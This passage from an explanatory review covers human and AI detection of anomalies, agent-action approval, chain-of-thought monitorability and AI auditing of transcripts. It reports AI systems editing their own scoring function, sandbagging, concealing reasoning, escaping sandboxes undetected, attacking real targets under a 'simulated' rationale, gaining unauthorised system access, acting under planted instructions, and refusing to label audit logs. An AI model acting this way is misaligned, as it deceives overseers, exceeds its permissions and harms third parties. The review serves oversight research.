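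Sun and colleagues classify this kind of blindness as a failure that no agent in the system can detect. Another incident in the appendix suggests that the way a system divides up its work can also lead agents to miss problems. An auditing agent checked that the right folders and the right number of files existed, then approved a set of results without opening the files. More than 30 of them contained only placeholder values. Another agent drafted a paper about the results, and people discovered the problem the next morning. The researchers then gave the same files to a single language model and told it only to take over the project and decide the next step. It opened the files and found the problem immediately. Because that test involved text files, it doesn't show whether a model would have questioned the videos.

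Using models from different companies didn't remove the need for a human reader either. During development, reviewers built on several companies' models gave high scores to a draft paper that people found absurd from its first sentence, which began "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted".

The developers chose these incidents to illustrate their system's limits. Without a count of the anomalies that the agents caught or people missed, the incidents can't show how often either happens.

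### Oddities in everyday photographs

*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice things that strike people as odd. The researchers collected photographs and screenshots from Reddit forums about confusing, irritating or unsafe situations. Five online workers described anything odd in each image. Expert annotators then checked and combined the descriptions, and the researchers left out images where it was debatable whether anything was wrong. The final set has 361 images, of which 309 contain a total of 334 oddities and 52 are normal.

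Researchers asked eight models to describe whatever was odd in each image. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of oddities that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. GPT-4o got the highest score, about 57%, when it was instructed to work through the image in several steps. With a simple instruction, the models scored between 25% and 51%.

The models did much better when they were told what was odd and only had to explain why. All eight were right more than 80% of the time. For missing objects, the detection score was 28% and the explanation score was 95%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the models often have the relevant common sense but fail to use it when they examine an image, much as some models invented answers about images that their activations had registered as blank. The explanation task may exaggerate this difference, because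 a model told that a chair is missing from a row can explain why that is odd without looking at the picture.

Models also reported problems where people saw none. One model reported the star beside a lift's "1" button as an anomaly, although such stars commonly mark the ground floor. Under the simple instruction, about half of GPT-4o's false reports were reasoning errors like this one, and most of the others came from misperceiving the image. GPT-4o did best on the oddities that people rated as surprising and easy to spot, so its reports would help a human reviewer least with the oddities that people also find hard to see.

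The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores don't measure what current models can do. They also don't show how much better one person would do, because the correct answers combine the observations of several human annotators. The annotators knew they were looking for oddities, and 86% of the images in the collection contained one. Someone who came across one of these photographs among hundreds of ordinary ones might notice less.

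## How reliably do people notice rare oddities?

People notice rare oddities much less reliably than common ones. In laboratory searches, they miss about 30% of targets that appear in only 1% or 2% of pictures. Experts who are busy with one task can look straight at something absurd and not report it. So a careful reviewer may miss an input that looks obviously wrong once somebody points it out. When anomalies are very rare, even an excellent reviewer's alarms will mostly be false.

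### Targets that seldom appear

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Ten of them could also press a key to reverse their previous answer. The d′ values below come from the group averages.

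| Share of pictures with a tool | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools missed, no corrections allowed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| False alarms, no corrections allowed | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| d′, no corrections allowed | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Tools missed, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Hits and false alarms fell together, so d′ stayed the same while people's criterion became stricter. The close agreement between the three d′ values is partly luck, since they are based on only about seven, four and six false alarms. But the pattern is typical. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity usually lowers both hits and false alarms and shortens the search when no target is present. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that some studies have also found a loss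 of sensitivity.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded from the corrections that many misses were slips, in which people had seen the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. With corrections, the remaining differences between 4% and 10% weren't statistically significant, although ten people are too few to rule out a smaller effect. The researchers doubted that such slips explained missed tumours, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and their participants took less than three seconds on average.

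A later test in a hospital suggests that rarity also matters for slower work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session (WBUR, *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare*, 2011). The session differed from clinical work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity even among novices, possibly because its task was easy.

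Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After one in four displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on displays with a target, their minds wandered more if targets were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of targets often added little to their predictions.

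Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering accounts for much, but not all, of the effect. The evidence is weaker than their title suggests, because people described their state of mind after answering. Fleck and Mitroff's participants often knew without being told that they had just made a mistake, and people who suspect a mistake may be more likely to say that their minds had wandered.

### Looking at something without noticing it

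People can also miss something because they are focused on an unrelated task. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, many of the people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla into chest scans and asked radiologists to look for lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. Of the radiologists, 83% didn't report the gorilla, and many of those had looked directly at it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, describes a case in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists overlooked evidence of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

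Experts don't necessarily notice oddities more reliably than novices. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in one of the fingerprints that professional analysts and novices were comparing. The analysts missed a large gorilla more often than the novices did. Robson and Tangen see this as a sign of skill, because experts learn to ignore whatever doesn't help them match prints. That is a reasonable defence of fingerprint analysts, but someone who reviews an AI system's inputs for anything strange needs to notice the things that a specialist learns to ignore.

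### How far scans resemble AI inputs

Reviewers don't have to search some AI inputs to find what is odd. When static fills the whole picture or the whole answer is a lone "{", a reviewer who looks can hardly miss it. Finding a single odd line in an agent's log, which may be very long, is more like finding a nodule in a scan. In both kinds of review the reviewer's answer is nearly always "this is fine", so both could be affected by a stricter criterion for calling something odd and by a wandering mind.

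Reviewing AI inputs may be harder than searching scans because the reviewer often doesn't know what the anomaly will look like. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for both specific objects and anything in certain categories. When the category targets were rarer than the specific ones, people missed 37.5% of the category targets, compared with 5% of the specific objects. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. A reviewer looking for "anything odd" in AI inputs has a much vaguer category to search for than any in that experiment.

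Each type of anomaly is also rarer than anomalies as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who regularly finds one kind of fault may still miss a rarer kind.

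People who review AI inputs have the advantage of being able to reopen an item, search text by computer and take longer over a suspicious case. Nobody seems to have measured the low-prevalence effect in these reviewers at realistic base rates, so the miss rates for tools and tumours show only what kind of problem to expect.

### One anomaly in ten thousand

Suppose a reviewer examines a million items, of which 100 are anomalous, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The reviewer flags 90 of the anomalies and 1% of the other 999,900 items, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are correct is

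90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 112. This reviewer has a d′ of about 3.6, far better than Anna and Ben's 2 in the earlier example. For half of the flags to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or one ordinary item in about 11,000.

These numbers make a stricter criterion look sensible. A reviewer of the same million items would catch 90 anomalies and raise about 7,000 false alarms at the rates Fleck and Mitroff measured when half of the pictures contained a tool. At the rates for their rarest targets, the reviewer would catch 69 and raise about 600, missing 21 more anomalies but avoiding about 6,400 unnecessary checks. People seem to drift towards the stricter criterion without anyone having decided whether avoiding those checks justifies the extra misses.

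### Approving what an agent does

AI agents often ask a person for permission before they send a file, spend money or delete something. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people catch harmful requests. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks to send it. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the request seems wrong only to someone who knows how the agent made the file.

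Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Separate groups of 20 saw different amounts of information. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the totals, where a hit is refusing a harmful request and a false alarm is refusing a legitimate one.

| What reviewers saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
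| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the outcome | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33 s |

More information made people both more discerning and more suspicious. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, organising them reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each layout.

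Harmful requests should be far rarer in practice. If 10 requests in 10,000 were harmful, people with the best display would stop about 8 of them and refuse about 1,415 legitimate ones.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these unrequested actions. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about.

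Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, because the study counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, whether or not the person was happy with it. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, the group asked to approve each action individually allowed 32% of the unrequested actions.

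People do even worse when nobody has asked them to look for problems. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

### Trusting the machine's verdict

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's verdict, can lead people to accept bad advice from a system or overlook a problem it didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

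*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result. People may also place undue trust in advice from other people. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians given inaccurate advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those given accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

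Fatigue can have the same result even when people don't trust the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, agents acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

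*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in ordinary lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

### What helps reviewers

Planting test items is among the best-supported ways to help people notice rare oddities. Airport screening software can insert a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notify the screener afterwards that it was fake. Becker and colleagues report that detection rates rose in airports that adopted this system compared with those that hadn't, though official performance data are secret.

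In one experiment, students searched for a rare T or O, and 80% of the planted items contained the same letter. Students found 78.9% of the real targets with that letter, up from 70.5% without planted items. Their hit rate for the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. So planted items mainly help people find targets like the planted ones, which is a serious limitation if the real anomaly could be anything.

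Some of the benefit may come from people becoming more willing to report a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of trials with common targets and feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but false alarms were too rare in their experiments to calculate d′.

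Planted items can also be used to measure how well reviewers detect anomalies. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted items, the hit rate for items of that kind probably lies between 79% and 96%. This range is weak evidence of how often reviewers catch real anomalies that are harder to see, and it overstates their performance if they can recognise the planted items.

A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. If their errors were independent, a second reviewer with the same error rates who checked only the flagged items in the million-item example would keep 81 real anomalies and about 100 false alarms, so 45% of the final flags would be correct. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite evidence that misses in a simple letter search are largely random, which favours a second look. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual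 search are due to the target* found that in some displays people missed the same target twice 12.8% of the time, compared with the 6.8% expected if misses were independent.

Studies disagree on whether using two readers reduces the low-prevalence effect itself, and paying both is expensive. Even so, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted items did not lead to higher sensitivity than a second reader did.

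When people compare items side by side and have to pick one, they can't answer "nothing here". Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, much as listeners had to choose between two clips in the forced-choice tests of garbled speech. The low-prevalence effect disappeared. But with this method, people pick an item from every display, including the great majority that contain no target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back. Comparison doesn't prevent inattentional blindness either, since Robson and Tangen's analysts were comparing fingerprints when they missed the gorilla.

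The case for shorter shifts is mostly indirect. If minds wander during long runs of ordinary items, shorter runs should help, but Dewis and colleagues didn't test this. Fleck and Mitroff's program offered a break after every 200 pictures in a session of about 80 minutes, and people still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Making people wait before they answer hasn't eliminated this effect either. Letting them correct their last answer takes little effort and worked well in Fleck and Mitroff's fast task, where the misses were often slips.

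In machine prioritisation, software chooses which items people see. A filter with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would cut the million items to 10,089 and raise the base rate from 0.01% to 0.9%. Anomalies would still be rare enough for people to miss many of them, and people would never see the ten that the filter missed.

People don't necessarily make better decisions when oddities make up a larger share of what they review. In a third group in Yan's study, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to people, including all seven that went beyond the task. People approved those seven 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% when they had to review every action. The difference could be chance, but the shorter list clearly didn't make people much stricter.

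A monitor that blocks actions doesn't depend on the person's attention. Hossain and colleagues built one that traces which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and for one agent it cut the share of harmful actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%. However, it checked explicit rules in scenarios written for the study, and a monitor can also miss problems outside what it checks.

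Shin gave language models written descriptions of scans that contained both a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the other problem 48% of the time and GPT-4o 8%. Both mentioned it almost every time when asked for all significant findings. In a test with 24 scenarios, a separate model with an open-ended instruction reported every finding that had been left out under the narrow instruction.

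## What can people learn from reading an AI agent's transcript?

A transcript shows what an agent did and often what it was trying to do, because many agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. How much people learn from it depends on whether they can understand that reasoning, whether it reflects what drove the agent's behaviour, and whether anyone has time to read it. A transcript that is easy to read can still be misleading, and a plain admission of cheating can go unseen.

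*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) gives an example of such an admission. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to build a system for solving a programming-contest problem. The model found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and edited the scoring function to always give itself a passing grade. In its reasoning text, it wrote that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct. Someone who saw only the edit might have mistaken it for a bug fix.

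The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), another of the institute's reports, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature. They consider reasoning text the most informative evidence that monitors currently have. Monitoring only an agent's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

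### Reasoning that people can't follow

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that o3's reasoning text kept using words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade" where they made no ordinary sense. "Disclaim" sometimes appeared twice in a row. "Watchers" was easier to interpret, since it seemed to refer to whoever might be checking on the model. Unlike the broken words and stray symbols in the garbled prompts that models can act on, these words are all familiar, but a reader can't tell what they contribute to the sentence.

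Jozdien (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, looked for illegible reasoning in 14 models. Many of them wrote reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, but gave their final answers in readable prose. The Claude models were the exception. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

Jozdien then made models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, and accuracy fell by 53%, so the models evidently relied on something in the removed parts. But when a model answered the same question several times, its more legible attempts were no more or less accurate than the others. If illegible text were a better way of thinking, we would expect attempts with more of it to succeed more often.

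The odd text has at least three possible explanations, with different implications for a reviewer. It may be shorthand, in which a word has a fairly stable meaning for the model that differs from its dictionary meaning. If so, a patient reader could learn the vocabulary, and replacing a word everywhere with its plain equivalent should do little harm to the model's answers.

The odd words may instead be a useless by-product of training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer, so training makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including words that didn't help. It doesn't penalise a useless "marinade". If the odd words have no effect, deleting them should leave the answers unchanged.

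The most worrying possibility is that the model uses the text to store or pass on information that a reader can't see. If so, rewording the text while keeping its apparent meaning should make the model's answers worse, because the hidden information would depend on the exact wording.

Jozdien's results don't fit any of these explanations neatly. The 53% drop is hard to explain if all the illegible text was useless. But it isn't good evidence of a hidden code, because illegible passages can contain ordinary numbers and intermediate results, and deleting them also leaves the model with a broken text unlike anything it would normally write. Jozdien found no link between legibility and accuracy, which suggests that much of the strangeness didn't help the model answer correctly. Different parts of the same passage could easily have different explanations.

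### Does the answer depend on what the text means?

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) reports tests that cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with a row of dots. The dots didn't improve the model's answers and rewording did little damage, so the benefit of reasoning came neither from the extra tokens nor from the exact wording. This is evidence against a hidden code in that model's reasoning. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks, but in others it would mostly have been the same without it. The model also predates the ones that produce the odd vocabulary, which were trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

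Other experiments show that a model can benefit from text whose meaning is unrelated to the problem. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained models to solve two artificial problems using rows of dots instead of written steps. The models couldn't solve the problems without the dots, but they learned to use the dots only with specially designed training data. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on problems paired with the written steps for different problems. These models did about as well as models trained on the correct steps.

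These models were specially trained on narrow tasks, so they are evidence of what can happen, not of what commercial agents do. Still, they show that when deleting a passage makes a model perform worse, the passage mattered to the computation, but possibly for reasons unrelated to anything a person could read in it.

### Readable reasons that aren't the real ones

A model's written reasoning can also be clear and still leave out what determined the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models the same questions with and without a hint. A model that switched to the hinted answer when given the hint had probably used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have found an ordinary argument for the answer and no sign of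 the hint.

A more serious example comes from an accident during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test by compromising software that other people rely on, which is called a supply-chain attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

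Anyone could read that reasoning, and a careful reader could see that it was bad. It is less clear whether the model was mistaken about its situation or whether its belief that the targets were simulated was a rationalisation that had little to do with why it attacked. Its answers to direct questions suggest a rationalisation, but a model can also answer inconsistently because the question changes what it considers. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

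This matters because "the model thought it was a test" sounds like an innocent explanation to a reviewer. If a model gives that explanation whether or not it is justified, the reviewer can learn little from seeing it in the transcript.

### Is reasoning text becoming less informative?

In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations recommended monitoring reasoning text alongside other safety methods. They described the approach as promising but imperfect, and warned that it may be fragile. AISI has since tracked several of the properties this monitoring depends on in tests of frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese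 technology news site 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working, based on how long the problem would take a strong student in mathematics competitions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best of the models tested earlier. For problems up to that level, readers can no longer conclude that a model did no reasoning because its transcript contains none.

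The researchers also instructed models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had trouble sustaining this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use, without such instructions.

In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach and do. The monitor could check their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, did so in 32%, so the rate didn't rise with every new model.

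The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all episodes (0.36 × 0.45). The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

AISI reports that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

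A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure that Anthropic applied to its own audits of Mythos 5.2. A judge model counted a transcript only if the audited model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. It counted 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The audits and the AISI test used different scenarios, so the difference between 43% and 96% doesn't measure how often suspicion was harmless. As cheema points out, the 43% also doesn't show whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

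*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Developers can make monitoring easier by replacing a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model matches the larger one's abilities but uses more computing power. Asking a model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its answers also helped.

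In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little ability to control what appeared in their reasoning. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control, and that base models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing anything down. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although they call both control over reasoning and the ability to solve problems without writing it down imperfect proxies for monitorability.

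These results mostly fit together. A model may have poor control over its reasoning but still more than its predecessor had. Long reasoning may be easier to monitor than short reasoning at any given time, even as newer models need less reasoning for the same problem. That would explain why AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires a long chain of reasoning. The results don't show how quickly the set of dangerous tasks that require written reasoning is shrinking. A 40-minute competition problem is a poor guide to that, because planning a long attack on a computer system is a different kind of work.

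The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For reasoning Z and output Y it is

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | Z) is what remains of it once Z is known. If the reasoning is irrelevant to the output, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero.

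The method improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by training them to compress their reasoning. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that hadn't been made harder to monitor. The formula doesn't require the text to be readable, since a private code could be as informative about the output as plain English, so the tests with monitors are better evidence than the reward itself. The work is also very new, and success on models with deliberately introduced defects may not carry over to problems that arise on their own in frontier models.

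### Who has time to read it?

Even clear and honest reasoning helps only if someone reads it. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computer systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August. According to Hall and Thompson, the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up without permission.

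If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 English words, they would total about 975 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work, and would have to remember the first transcript while reading the last.

METR's small team therefore used AI models to do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000. The team had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text the models could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million.

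The investigators described the AI agents they relied on as often unreliable and said that errors might remain. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they used, would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. This is a problem when the transcript may contain invalid justifications like those of Mythos 5. The investigators also said that their analysis wasn't robust to deception by the reviewing agents.

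Reviewers can also miss transcripts when there are very many of them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts it should have included, and that staff found a fourth incident when they scanned that set in August.

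The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed all of them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is fairly reassuring about incidents that leave such traces. But the earlier search had missed the fourth incident because it didn't include the relevant transcripts, and reading the 141,000 it did include more carefully would not have revealed it.

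### How well AI auditors do

Since models will do most of the reading, it matters how often they are right. Hall and Thompson tested this on MALT, a collection of METR's logs of models working on programming and research tasks. People had labelled some of the logs for misbehaviour, including reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The models auditing the logs included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two others, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs.

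The best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate. Every auditor flagged o3's edit to its own scoring function. The sandbagging cases were more artificial, because researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed those instructions from its reasoning. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how well auditors would detect a model that underperformed without such instructions. People also supplied the labels, so an auditor that noticed something they had missed would have been marked wrong.

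How many of an auditor's flags are correct again depends on the base rate. Suppose 2,000 of 62,000 transcripts contain reward hacking and the auditor catches all of them. It will also flag 5% of the other 60,000, which is 3,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then

2,000 / (2,000 + 3,000) = 40%

Hall and Thompson conclude that false alarms make the models they tested unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

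They consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, and simple arithmetic shows why. False alarms don't spoil an estimate if their rate is known. In the example, the auditor flags 5,000 of 62,000 transcripts, or 8.06%. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the share flagged, the true share of bad transcripts is

(r − f) / (h − f) = (0.0806 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 3.2%

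which is 2,000 out of 62,000. Nobody has to find out which flags were correct. The estimate does depend on h and f being the same for the new transcripts as for the labelled ones, and it becomes very uncertain when misbehaviour is much rarer than false alarms. If the true share were 0.1%, a small error in f would swamp it.

Developers can also choose to make an auditor less suspicious. AISI used a model to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It repeatedly adjusted the model to reduce false alarms and then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. AISI describes the resulting counts as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases.

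### What strange or ordinary text is worth as evidence

Odd wording in a transcript is evidence of misconduct only if it appears more often when a model is misbehaving than when it isn't. Jozdien found illegible reasoning in models that were just answering questions, and more of it when the questions were hard. An agent working on a hard but legitimate task could therefore produce more strange text than one working on an easy but forbidden task. Nobody seems to have measured how often odd wording and misconduct occur together. Until someone does, a passage full of "disclaim" and "overshadow" is a reason to check what the agent did, but it doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong.

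An ordinary-looking transcript isn't proof of good behaviour either, but it is some evidence. Suppose that 2,000 of the same 62,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and the auditor catches 80% of those. It clears 57,000 transcripts without sandbagging and 400 with it. A cleared transcript then has about a 0.7% chance of containing sandbagging, down from 3.2% before the audit. That risk may be acceptable for a harmless task. But if the agent has access to a hospital's systems, a reviewer would want evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, such as records of which files it changed and which computers it contacted.

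## What can people learn from looking at activations?

People can often learn from a model's activations what subject it is processing, and sometimes why it behaved strangely, but they can't conclude from normal-looking activations that an input is normal. Activations are appealing as evidence because they don't depend on the model's own account of what it did. But people always read them through some translation, such as an image that strongly excites part of the network, a set of top-scoring examples or a description in words. A translation can leave out information a reviewer needs or add things that weren't in the activations.

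### Pictures that excite a unit

The oldest approach examines one unit at a time. A unit is a small part of a network, such as a single filter that scans the whole image, and researchers summarise its response to an image as one number. They can run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that produce the highest numbers. They can also use feature visualisation, in which a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The result tends to look like noise unless extra rules are added to smooth it.

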